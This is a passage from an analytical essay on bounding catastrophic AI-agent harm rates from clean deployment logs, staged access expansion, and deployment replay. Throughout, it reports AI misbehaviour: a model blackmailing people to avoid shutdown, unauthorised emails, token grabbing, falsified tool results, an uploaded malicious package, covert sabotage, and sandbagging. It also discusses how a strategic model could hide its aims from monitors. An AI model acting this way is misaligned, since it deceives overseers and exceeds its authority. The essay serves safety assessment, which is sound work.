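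Small changes in the opportunity share have little effect on the bound. If the share rises by half, the bound goes from three in a billion to 4.5 in a billion. Large increases are a problem, and giving an agent wider access can cause a very large one.

### When the opportunity share rises

In the running example, the log holds a billion clean agent runs, of which 1,000 were opportunities. Suppose the developer then connects the agent to many more live systems, so that a million of next year's billion runs are opportunities. Projecting the log's upper bound on harms per run gives a limit of about 3 harms for the year. But the upper bound per opportunity is 0.3%, so the log can't rule out about 3,000 harms, although the system might cause none.

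In general, if next year has M runs and an opportunity share of q′, the bound is

expected harms ≤ 3 × (M/N) × (q′/q).

Anyone who projects the rate per run is setting the last factor to 1.

That factor can jump even if users' requests stay the same. Suppose human reviewers must approve the agent's actions in 99 of every 100 runs where it could otherwise do the harm, and they would refuse any harmful action. If the developer drops the approval step, the number of opportunities immediately rises a hundredfold. The old log still gives some evidence about the extra runs, because the reviewers would have seen any harmful request. If they saw none, an assessor can reasonably count the reviewed runs as trials for accidents, since a careless agent makes mistakes with or without a reviewer, but they are poor trials for deliberate harm if the agent knew that someone was checking.

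The formula also assumes that new opportunities are like the old ones, so that p stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Applying a result from one environment to another would require measuring how much stress each puts on the software, and they knew of no way to do that. The number of opportunities is a crude measure of that stress, because it accounts for how often chances to cause harm arise but not for how tempting or confusing they are.

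Assessors can give an old record partial credit in a new setting. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has a clean record in winter and must now drive in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. In the paper's numerical example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count for only as much as about 120 summer ones, and the credit levels off as the winter record grows. The exact ratio depends on beliefs assumed for illustration, and the paper omits the proof.

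When an agent gains wider access, its new deployment is almost certainly worse per run than the old one, so the premise behind the 120 fails. An assessor could still argue that the new deployment is no worse per opportunity, but that claim needs its own support, and a count of difficult scenarios is not enough.

### How far a clean record reaches

Even when p does stay the same, a record supports confidence only so far ahead. Under the uniform prior, the chance that the next opportunity is clean after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If it is, the record has grown by one, and the chance for the opportunity after that is (n + 2)/(n + 3). Over the next m opportunities, each numerator cancels the denominator before it:

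(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

When m equals n, this probability is almost exactly one half, so after a thousand opportunities without a failure, the odds of getting through another thousand without one are about even. Littlewood and Strigini derive the same result for hours of operation. They point out that an observer with no prior knowledge would have to see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of another billion.

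The table applies the formula to the running example, in which the log has 1,000 clean opportunities. The last two columns convert the number of future opportunities into time, at the old rate of 1,000 a year and the new rate of a million a year.

| Opportunities ahead (m) | Chance of no harm | Time at the old rate | Time at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 4 days | 5 minutes |
| 52 | 95% | 19 days | 27 minutes |
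| 111 | 90% | 6 weeks | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1 year | 9 hours |
| 10,000 | 9% | 10 years | 4 days |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 1 year |

A year's clean record gives 95% confidence that no catastrophic behaviour will occur for about 19 days if nothing changes, but for less than half an hour after the wider access begins.

Most developers would call this estimate far too pessimistic, with some reason. The uniform prior assumes a 50% chance of harm at the first opportunity, and nobody would release a product they thought was that dangerous. With a Beta(1, b) prior, the formula becomes (n + b)/(n + b + m), so a larger b means more initial trust. If b is 10,000, the chance of no harm in the next 1,000 opportunities is 92% after the clean log, but it was already 91% before the log, so the developer's confidence comes almost entirely from the prior.

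In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how confident an assessor must already be that a system will never fail in order to support a given projection. They use conservative Bayesian inference, with this prior probability as the assessor's only stated belief. Only the ratio of future to past operation then matters. The next table converts their results to a record of 1,000 clean opportunities and a target of 95% confidence that no harm will follow.

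| Opportunities ahead | Prior probability needed that the system never causes the harm |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7% |
| 200 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 82% |
| 5,000 | 92% |
| 100,000 | 95% |

The record adds considerably to the assessor's confidence in the upper rows. It adds hardly any in the last row, because the assessor has to start with about as much confidence as they hope to end with.

A prior like that seems impossible to justify for accidents, since a system as complicated as a language model will presumably make any given mistake eventually. It is easier to defend for deliberate harm, because a model might have no inclination to cause it. But the log can't justify the prior, because a model that causes the harm once in a million opportunities would still have a 99.9% chance of causing none in a thousand.

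A weaker belief, that p is tiny but not zero, is easier to defend and nearly as useful over a small number of opportunities. Someone convinced that p is below one in a million can ignore the risk over the next 1,000 opportunities, because the probability of at least one harm is at most 0.1%. Over the next million opportunities, that probability could be as high as 63%, which is too high to ignore.

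The evidence for such beliefs has to come from how developers built and tested the system, and engineers have a mixed record of judging that evidence. Bishop and colleagues mention that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both systems were expensive and heavily checked. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on two decades of such work and complained that nobody was recording how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. The equivalent for AI would be a record of how often models that passed a safety test later did what the test was supposed to rule out.

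### Widening access in stages

If a record supports only a small extrapolation, the natural response is to widen access a little, wait, and widen it again. Bishop and colleagues formalise this for fleets of self-driving vehicles. Their "confidence horizon" is the amount of future operation that a clean record supports at a chosen level of confidence, and the fleet may grow only as fast as this horizon permits.

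Expanding a fleet shortens the horizon. In one of their examples, a company runs five vehicles in a restricted site for two years and then adds ten a month. The horizon immediately drops to 10 months, because many more vehicles will be using up the same allowance. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps it above 15 months. Access for AI agents can expand faster than a fleet, because a software company can give every customer's agent a new permission overnight, while vehicles have to be built first.

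The formula for the next m opportunities gives a rule for when to widen an AI agent's access. Under the uniform prior, a 95% chance of no harm during a next stage of m opportunities requires at least 19m − 1 clean opportunities beforehand. For 90% the requirement is 9m − 1, and for 99% it is 99m − 1. A developer who expects the next stage to contain 100 opportunities needs 1,899 clean ones first, at 95%. The running example has only 1,000, which is enough for a next stage of at most 52 opportunities at that level.

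Following this rule strictly is very slow. Each stage can add only about 5% to the record, so growing it from 1,000 clean opportunities to a million takes about 135 stages. The chance of getting through all of them without harm is 0.95¹³⁵, or 0.1%, the same as the formula gives for one jump, so staging doesn't make a first harm any less likely along the way.

Widening access in stages reduces the number of harms that happen before somebody can react. Suppose the true harm rate is 0.3% per opportunity and people take a week to discover a harm. At a million opportunities a year, a week contains about 19,000 opportunities and nearly 60 harms. At 2,000 a year, it contains about 38 opportunities and most likely zero or one harm. Each stage should also last much longer than harms take to surface. Otherwise, the developer will count opportunities as clean before anyone could have known whether they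 led to harm.

This works well when the first harm is bearable, but not when it could be a catastrophe, so each stage also needs a limit on how much damage one opportunity can do. For an agent that pays invoices, for example, an opportunity could be any payment it could send irrecoverably to the wrong account. Under the uniform prior, after n clean payments, the expected number of bad payments among the next m is m/(n + 2), so the expected loss is at most that number times the spending limit per payment. To keep the expected loss at or below $1,000 over the next 1,000 payments, the developer needs 998 clean payments before allowing a limit of $1,000 each, and 9,998 before allowing $10,000.

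The developer can set similar limits by giving the agent a copy of the database instead of the original, restricting it to one customer, or holding each irreversible action for a day before it takes effect. A holding period is particularly useful because the developer can see attempts to cause harm without letting them succeed, and can count each one as a failure when deciding whether to widen access.

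The invoice calculation has a serious weakness because it treats a clean payment of $100 as a full trial for a payment of $10,000. That is reasonable for typing errors, but a strategic system might behave perfectly until the limit was high enough to be worth the risk, and so pass every stage that could safely have exposed it. If only payments at the new limit count, n starts at zero at every stage, and people have to check the first payments individually. The record from the lower limits is then worth much less than its length suggests, though raising the limit in stages, even with a slow start at each one, is still better than raising it all at once.

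A single harm should also lower confidence by more than adding one failure to the count would. In Bishop and colleagues' method, it disproves the belief that the system never fails and removes all the confidence built on that belief. They think this is reasonable early in a deployment, when an acceptably safe system should have had no accidents yet. For an AI agent, a harm would mean withdrawing the new permissions, not just pausing at the current stage.

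### Internal use at AI developers

Models tend to have the widest access inside the companies that build them, where traffic is smallest. Delaney and colleagues write that internal models and the employees who use them can often reach training infrastructure, safety evaluations, model weights, security controls and the company's own code. Some employees also use versions without the usual safety filters. Companies that want AI to automate their research will have to grant even more access, because a model doing that work needs computing power and the freedom to run experiments.

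A small log can contain many opportunities for serious harm. If one internal run in a thousand is such an opportunity, a million internal runs contain as many as the billion public runs in the running example. The internal runs also offer opportunities for different harms. For instance, customers' conversations offer no chance to corrupt the company's own safety tests, so a public record of any length contains no trials for that harm.

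The order of events makes this worse, because developers usually deploy a model internally before it has a public record. Anthropic used a version of its model Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. Halfway through a period like that, with steady use and a clean log, the uniform prior gives only about even odds that the second half will also be clean. On the first day there is no log. Delaney and colleagues also note that internal models go through many short-lived variants. Strictly, each variant starts a new count.

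They recommend that a company whose safety argument has broken down should send the regulator a full update within 14 days. That is too slow to control access, though it may be quick for a report, because 14 days at the running example's new rate would contain about 38,000 opportunities. A company should redo the projection before it grants the access, and start with tight limits like those it would use for a first public stage.

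### How fast agents are gaining permissions

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly the opportunity share is rising, but *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracks downloads of 177,436 agent tools over 16 months. The tools are built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. Tools that change something, rather than only reading it, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, and from 21% to 71% among tools built by registered companies. General-purpose tools, which let an agent act in an unrestricted environment, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of them can take actions.

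The number of available tools grew even faster, from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. Over the same period, the share of new tool servers with signs that AI helped write them rose from 6% to 62%.

If opportunities rose in proportion to the share of action tools, the opportunity share would have grown by a factor of about 2.4, and a bound of three in a billion runs would now be about seven in a billion. This increase is much smaller than the thousandfold rise in the running example, which would probably require a change in the kind of product, such as turning a chat service into an agent with access to customers' accounts.

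But these figures count downloads rather than uses, and they count a tool that adds a calendar entry the same as one that moves money. Catastrophic opportunities may depend on a few dozen tools that would barely affect the totals, so these opportunities could multiply many times while the overall share rose only slowly. Autonomy is also growing. The longest turns in Anthropic's coding agent nearly doubled in about three months. On this evidence, a developer shouldn't project a rate per run even one year ahead without checking whether the share has changed.

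### Signs of a wrong projection

The clearest sign is something in the new traffic that the old log didn't contain. An assessor can list every combination of tool, permission and type of customer in the old log, then have software check each new run against the list. Suppose one run in 100,000 uses a new tool that can open a dam's floodgates. The old log has no trials with that tool, so it puts no limit on p for those runs. The worst-case harm rate across all traffic is then one in 100,000, more than 3,000 times the old bound of three in a billion. Replaying old conversations through a new model, as OpenAI does to predict the model's behaviour, has the same gap when the tools are new.

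The list would miss other changes. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) names several that can alter an agent from within, including changes to its prompt, its persistent memory, its learned skills and the other agents it calls on. It adds that an agent's authority can become inappropriate even if the agent hasn't changed. A customer might cancel a nightly backup or point a tool at a more important database, and the developer would see the same tool calls before and after. Customers know about these changes, so a contract could require them to report each one before it takes effect.

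The developer should also keep counting opportunities, with the same definition and the same audit, because a projection covers a fixed number of opportunities rather than a fixed period. If the record supported a projection over 52 more opportunities and the count reaches 52 in three days instead of 19, the projection stops applying after those three days, even if nothing has gone wrong. A rise in stopped attempts per opportunity is a more urgent warning, since it suggests that p has changed as well. Runs with a new combination of tool, permission and customer should go back to the first stage, with the tightest limits, and start their own count at zero.

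## Whether good behaviour in ordinary interactions counts as evidence

In the running example, counting only opportunities for serious harm means giving no weight to 999,999,000 of the billion agent runs. Many people who work with AI systems would object that a system willing to do great harm should also have smaller faults, such as lying about its work, cutting corners or using permissions that nobody gave it. Ordinary work offers constant chances for such faults, so a billion runs without any look like good evidence about the system's general dispositions, which also affect what it does when the stakes are high.

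People use ordinary behaviour to judge what others would do in situations that have never come up. Carlsmith gives the example of a best friend, Bob, who has never had a chance to kill him. Carlsmith can still be quite confident that Bob wouldn't take one. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he also observes that people worried about AI often treat bad behaviour as evidence that safe systems are hard to build, but don't treat the absence of more bad behaviour as evidence that they're easy to build. He argues that anyone who learns from the bad cases should learn from the good ones too.

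Confidence in Bob depends partly on what we know about other people. Almost everyone has had many chances to kill a friend, very few have done it, and we know something about how those few behaved beforehand. We have no comparable record of AI systems that had a chance to cause a catastrophe. Still, the objection is right that ordinary runs could provide some evidence, and with a billion runs, even a tiny amount from each would matter.

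### How much credit an ordinary run earns

Let m be the number of ordinary interactions, and let a be the fraction of an opportunity that each is worth as evidence. The effective sample size is then

n + am.

One way to give a a concrete meaning is to suppose that a system with harm rate p per opportunity also commits some revealing small fault at a rate of ap per ordinary interaction. The chance of a log with no harms and no revealing faults is

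(1 − p)ⁿ × (1 − ap)ᵐ ≈ e^(−p(n + am)),

which is nearly the same as the chance of getting through n + am opportunities without harm. The table applies this to the running example, with n = 1,000 and m rounded to one billion.

| Credit per ordinary run (a) | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound on harm rate per opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,100 | 0.27% |
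| 1 in a million | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 1 in a thousand | About 1 million | 3 in a million |
| 1 | About 1 billion | 3 in a billion |

If an ordinary run gives less than about one ten-millionth as much evidence as a real opportunity to cause serious harm, the ordinary runs together add little. At one millionth, they double the total evidence, and at one thousandth, they far outweigh the real opportunities.

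The runs count as evidence in this way only if they are also free of small faults, and real agents do have small faults. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 mentions that the model sometimes sent unauthorised emails to complete a task, grabbed authentication tokens, or falsified the results of tools that had failed. Suppose *a* is one in a thousand and reviewers find 1,000 revealing faults among the billion ordinary runs, or one per million runs. If all of these faults come from the disposition that would cause the serious harm, *p* is about 0.1%, more than 300 times the bound of three in a million that a faultless log would have given. If some have other causes, *p* is lower.

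Anthropic thinks the small faults come from a model that is too eager to finish its tasks, and it sees no sign of a more specific dangerous goal. That may well be correct. But a developer who dismisses small faults as irrelevant to serious harm can't then count every run without one as evidence of safety. It would be more consistent to name in advance the faults that would be evidence of a risk of serious harm, such as hiding an action from a monitor, and then search the ordinary runs for those.

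### Why a clean log cannot determine the credit

A system that never causes the harm has a p of zero, so it will produce a clean log whatever the value of a, because a only appears multiplied by p. Another system might cause the harm in 0.1% of its opportunities but behave perfectly otherwise, so that a is zero. The thousand clean opportunities favour the harmless system over this one by the same factor of 2.7 as before. The billion ordinary runs don't change that factor, because they are equally likely under both systems.

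The choice between them depends on an assumption about how behaviour generalises from low stakes to high ones. An assessor who is unsure about that assumption might hope to count good behaviour in ordinary interactions as partial evidence. Suppose they think a is either one in a thousand or zero. For each possible harm rate, they can average the chance of a clean log over the two cases, then find the rate at which this average falls to 5%.

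| Confidence that a is 1 in a thousand, not zero | 95% upper bound on harm rate per opportunity |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.23% |
| 90% | 0.07% |
| 95% | 8 in a million |
| 99% | 3 in a million |

If a developer thinks good behaviour in ordinary interactions has a 50% chance of generalising to situations where the AI could cause serious harm, counting those interactions lowers the upper bound on the rate of catastrophic behaviour by only about a quarter. The bound falls much further only if the developer is about as confident that the behaviour generalises as they want to be in the bound. For example, a developer who claims 95% confidence based on ordinary traffic needs to be roughly 95% confident that the traffic is relevant.

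If the system is known to do the harm, *p* is above zero, so data can help to determine *a*. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on the earlier model Claude Opus 4 describes simulated scenarios in which models take extreme actions tens of per cent of the time. In some extreme situations, Opus 4 tried to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. Such actions were rare and hard to elicit overall, and they did not seem to reflect any tendency in ordinary use.

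Suppose a model does this in 20% of staged scenarios, and a billion ordinary interactions contain no related fault. The upper bound on ap is three in a billion, so with p = 0.2, a is at most 1.5 in 100 million. The billion interactions would then count as no more than 15 opportunities. These numbers are hypothetical, and a contrived scenario may not closely resemble a real chance to do harm, but frequent failures in staged scenarios with none in ordinary use would seriously undermine the assumption that a is large.

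### Different credit for different routes to harm

An assessor can estimate *a* from three factors: the share of ordinary runs that test the relevant fault, how much evidence each of those runs gives compared with an opportunity to cause serious harm, and the share of small faults that somebody notices. The last factor is easy to forget, but nobody investigates every small fault, such as a misplaced file, even if reviewers search hard for catastrophes.

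The values in the next table are invented, and someone who knew a product's logs could justify different ones. They illustrate why the same value of *a* shouldn't be used for every kind of harm.

| Route to harm | Runs that test it | Worth of each | Faults noticed | Credit (a) | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | 1 in 100 | 1/10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% |
| Overreach | 1 in 100 | 1/100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 0.15% |
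| Help for malicious users | 1 in 1,000 | 1/100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in a million | 0.15% |
| A goal that appears only in rare situations | Almost none | – | – | Near zero | 0.3% |
| A strategic system | None, unless it slips | – | – | Near zero | 0.3% |

Good behaviour in ordinary interactions counts most as evidence that an agent won't cause serious harm through carelessness. The same mistaken command could wipe a practice table or a pension register, and the agent may not know which one it is working on. An agent that deletes thousands of unimportant files without an error has shown a skill it would need with important ones. This evidence is still limited, because chances to cause serious harm often arise in systems that are older, stranger or more complicated than the ones the agent usually works on.

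Overreach means doing more than the user authorised. Ordinary work tests for it mainly when something blocks the agent and the only way forward is to exceed its instructions. Results from one product may not carry over to another. With prompting, Anthropic could reduce Opus 4.6's overreach in coding, but not when the model operated a computer through the screen. A billion clean coding runs would therefore be weak evidence about an agent that operates a hospital's booking system through the screen.

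Most conversations contain no harmful request, so they provide no evidence about whether the model would refuse one. Refusals of mildly harmful requests are stronger evidence, but a model that refuses in one setting may not refuse in another. In new evaluations of screen-based work, Anthropic found Opus 4.6 and its predecessor more susceptible to misuse, and in some cases they knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons.

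The fourth row shows that a can be near zero without any scheming. Anthropic uses the term context-dependent misalignment for a model that takes on a dangerous goal in a narrow set of situations and elsewhere neither pursues nor hides it. For example, somebody might have poisoned the training data so that a certain phrase triggers sabotage. Runs without the phrase would be clean because the model had nothing to conceal. Anthropic concedes that its case against this kind of misalignment is weaker than its case against a goal that the model pursues everywhere, and that it knows of no way to rule this kind out fully.

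A dangerous AI system that acts strategically would generally behave well in ordinary interactions. Good behaviour there is therefore no evidence against this kind of danger, unless such a system would sometimes give itself away.

### From safe inputs to dangerous ones

Carlsmith probably makes the most careful case against too readily counting good behaviour in ordinary interactions as evidence of safety. He argues that once developers rely on an AI's motives for safety, they give it options that could lead to catastrophe and trust it to reject them. They can't test whether it will do so without risking catastrophe, so they must use evidence from safe inputs to predict its behaviour on dangerous ones. If they are wrong, they may not get a second attempt. He calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

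Carlsmith doesn't think the problem is hopeless. People have got some complex projects right on the first attempt that mattered, such as the moon landing. The AI also doesn't have to behave well on every imaginable dangerous input, only on those it will actually receive. Good behaviour on a first set of these inputs is meaningful evidence about the developers' methods, although it must still generalize to each new set.

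But inferring behaviour on dangerous inputs from behaviour on safe ones is harder for AI than for Bob. People may misjudge behaviour even on safe inputs, and so reward a system for lies they failed to notice. Some inputs can't be tested, since nobody can show a model a world in which someone has really cured cancer to see what it would do there. The system's reasoning is largely opaque. It may also be faking good behaviour, in which case more tests would only produce more faked results.

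Carlsmith treats the last of these, whether the system is faking good behaviour, as the crux. If it isn't faking, researchers can study similar transitions that are safe, for example by checking whether good behaviour with a $10 budget predicts good behaviour with a $1,000 one. They can then estimate a, the credit given to ordinary runs. If the system is faking, the estimate means very little. Any claim that counts ordinary runs as evidence therefore needs a separate argument that the system isn't faking.

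In the later essay, Carlsmith takes some comfort from current models, whose good behaviour carries over fairly well to situations unlike their training, though he calls casual comfort of this kind premature. He compares the models with image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they seem to recognise pictures differently from us. This suggests that the credit fraction a is above zero for current models in somewhat unfamiliar situations, but a chance to seize power may be more than somewhat unfamiliar.

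### Whether current models could hide a harmful aim

The separate argument in Anthropic's risk reports rests mainly on the premise that current models are too unreliable to keep a consistent harmful aim secret. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that were stable across interactions. Anthropic argued that if the model had attempted sabotage, it would "fail visibly often enough" for people to notice.

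The size of the record strengthens the argument. Suppose a model with a hidden aim reveals it only once in every 100 million runs. If someone monitored a billion runs, they would see ten slips on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 22,000. So a model that makes arithmetic errors and deletes files by accident, as Opus 4.6 did in testing, doesn't seem capable of hiding such an aim through a billion runs without a slip.

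Anthropic tested the required skill more directly in SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which a model must complete a harmful side task while appearing to do only its main one. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time with extended reasoning that a monitor could read, and 16% without extended reasoning. Anthropic infers that a model with this level of skill and a real hidden goal would almost certainly be caught.

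That inference is sound for a model that keeps trying, but a strategic system may need to succeed only once, at a time it chooses. An 18% chance would be alarming if completing the side task caused a catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledges this limit. Its evidence is strongly reassuring about harms that need long, reliable execution, but less so about harms that a single action could cause.

Attempts to train misaligned models on purpose provide further support. Anthropic reports that small changes to its normal training didn't readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment. One model with an implanted goal readily revealed it until researchers gave the model intensive extra training. In another exercise, investigators identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared the two harmless ones. In a third, an automated auditor caught seven of ten odd behaviours, but one it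 missed was a form of passive sandbagging that looked like ordinary weakness. Most of these models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and only one exercise involved extensive work to make the trait hard to find.

The weakest point in treating good ordinary behaviour as evidence is the assumption that a model with a harmful aim would constantly have to hide it. A model might do its work well until an obvious chance to cause harm arrived. It would have nothing to conceal in ordinary runs, so it could not slip. Anthropic raises this possibility in a footnote about models that have dangerous goals but don't believe they have yet been in a situation where acting on them makes sense. It replies that this would require implausibly strong awareness and complex reasoning.

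The reply is reasonable if the model has to recognise a subtle chance to cause harm, but less convincing if the chance is obvious. In tests of whether Opus 4 could plan its own sabotage, it did extremely badly when it had to misbehave rarely enough to escape spot checks, but was somewhat competent when monitored and unmonitored cases were plainly different. Anthropic ran a test of this kind on Opus 4.6, but could not get the model to try properly and put no confidence in the result. That leaves a gap in the evidence, because a clean log might conceal a system that misbehaves too rarely to show up in testing.

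METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) similarly argued that a model may be able to hide a goal without writing anything about it, so Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that none of the evaluations would reveal. METR also disagreed that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since the model might be waiting for a more capable successor or a better chance. METR still thought hidden misalignment unlikely, based on experience with previous models and Opus 4's limited abilities, and agreed that the risk was low.

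In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic also relies on evidence from earlier models. It argues that they were widely used, including in fairly high-stakes work, and that a consistent harmful aim would probably have produced warning signs by then. Anthropic says this argument can't be applied to every future model, since it requires a predecessor with similar training and comparable abilities, and a record that people have examined closely. Anthropic also allows that a model might decide it could not risk being caught and so do nothing noticeable for months, but considers this very unlikely without some earlier failures.

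In its 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". Millions of users soon discover what a model can do, so the lack of such demonstrations is some evidence that the model lacks certain dangerous capabilities. A model that lacks the ability to cause a harm has no opportunities to cause it. Some of the reassurance from ordinary traffic is therefore about how common opportunities are, not how the model would behave when it had one.

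METR noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's pre-release assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. Since even a careful assessment can miss minor misbehaviour, an ordinary log may contain some even when none has been reported.

In June, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk from its newer model Mythos 5 "very low". In August, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). According to an account on Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but chose the more cautious rating because the incidents had made it less certain.

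No one can convert that change into a value for a, because the ratings aren't probabilities, but it is what one would expect if a is small. A few incidents in test runs counted for more than the ordinary use that continued around them. The incidents were much closer to real opportunities to cause serious harm than any number of requests to fix a spreadsheet would be.

### Varying the stakes

Researchers could estimate a, the fraction of a high-stakes opportunity that one low-stakes task counts as, by giving the same models matched tasks that differ only in how much damage a fault would do. Suppose each model gets 10,000 low-stakes tasks and 1,000 staged high-stakes versions. One model misbehaves in 50 low-stakes tasks (0.5%) and ten high-stakes ones (1%), so each low-stakes task counts as about half an opportunity. A second model also misbehaves in ten high-stakes tasks but in none of the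 low-stakes ones. The upper bound on its low-stakes rate is 0.03%, so each low-stakes task counts as at most 3% of an opportunity.

These fractions apply only to ordinary runs that resemble the test tasks. If one ordinary run in 100 resembles them, and reviewers notice one in 100 small faults, then *a* is about one in 20,000 for the first model and at most three in a million for the second. Someone assessing a new model would not know which of the two it resembled, so they would have to use the lower value.

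Anthropic ran a small test of this kind in its investigation of the 2026 incidents. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to the public library that most Python software comes from, while repeatedly writing that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic then edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real-world harm and still took offensive actions.

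The edit made the harm look more real but no larger, and it started from a single incident. It is still evidence that misbehaviour in a setting that a model calls fake can persist when the harm looks more real. This partly supports the objection from general dispositions, because it suggests that small or apparently harmless faults predict serious ones. It is therefore a reason to worry about a log with faults, but it gives little help in deciding how far to trust a log without them.

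A comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, however, shows how good behaviour in one kind of run can fail to carry over to another. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview did not go rogue when it was given a fresh research task. When testers started it partway through a course of sabotage, it continued at twice the rate of its predecessors, and did so covertly most of the time. An assessor who had seen only the fresh tasks would have had no warning of this. The comparison varied the starting point but not the stakes.

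High-stakes simulations alone can't establish the missing fraction. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe agents that covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. To learn the fraction from scenarios like these, researchers would also need to see how the same models behave in low-stakes versions, for instance with a $20 expense claim in place of a major fraud. The comparison would be most useful for studying carelessness and overreach. A strategic system that recognised the tests could behave well at every level of stakes, and its results would then not show how it would act outside them.

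## Using targeted sampling to estimate rare failures

If ordinary interactions give little evidence about catastrophic behaviour, an evaluator needs more trials of interactions in which the model could cause serious harm. Waiting for these to occur in deployment is slow, and any harm would be real. It is safer to take interactions from an old log and have a new model respond to them in a simulation. The evaluator can also choose which ones to replay and how often.

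### Replaying old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests a model before release by replaying conversations. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and has the new model replace the old model's reply, given everything up to that point. A grading model then checks each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the released model. After the release, OpenAI runs the same grader on live traffic to measure how far off the forecast was. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

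OpenAI's usual test for disallowed content consists of prompts that had already made a model misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods in the 13 cases where the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%) and the usual test in seven (54%). The sample is small, and three of the usual test's six misses concerned extremist content, where none of its prompts drew an unsafe reply from any model. In live traffic, extremist replies became about 18 times as common from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, though they rose only from 0.1 to 2 per 100,000. When other kinds of misbehaviour are included, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

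Predicting the rate itself is harder. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. But they were more accurate than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

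The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mostly to differences between the simulation and the live product, and estimate that a perfect copy of the product would have left no error larger than about 2.5-fold. Those differences may be fixable, but the simulation underestimated the failure rate, which is the more dangerous kind of error. If a claimed harm rate of 0.3% were too low by the same factor, the true rate would be about 6%.

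### How rare a failure plain replay can find

Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour must be for their audit to detect it. They sampled about 700,000 replies from live traffic after GPT-5.4's release, and assumed that the audit would detect any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.00286% would occur 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. With up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. The detection threshold is therefore about 0.003%, or nearly 30,000 occurrences in a billion replies, provided the audit does detect every behaviour that occurs at least ten times.

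OpenAI says that, for misbehaviour it already tracks, the simulation can't be expected to measure rates below one in 200,000 messages, which is 5,000 in a billion. Both limits are far too high for measuring rates of catastrophe. In the running example, only 1,000 of a billion agent runs were opportunities for serious harm, so even a model that caused harm at every opportunity would be well below either limit.

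The study itself includes a similar warning. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance is about 10%, and an evaluator would need about 30 million replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

It also warns that old conversations may give a model no chance to misuse new tools. The main sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from the API and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Chances to do serious damage are probably most common in this excluded traffic. In a separate experiment, OpenAI replayed about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. A second model imitated the tools' responses, because an unreleased model with live tools could do the damage the evaluators were trying to predict.

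### Sampling more from risky conversations

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is more likely, then correct for the oversampling. The simplest way is stratified sampling, in which the evaluator divides the log into groups and decides how many interactions to draw from each.

Suppose a developer has a log of ten million agent runs and can afford 10,000 replays.

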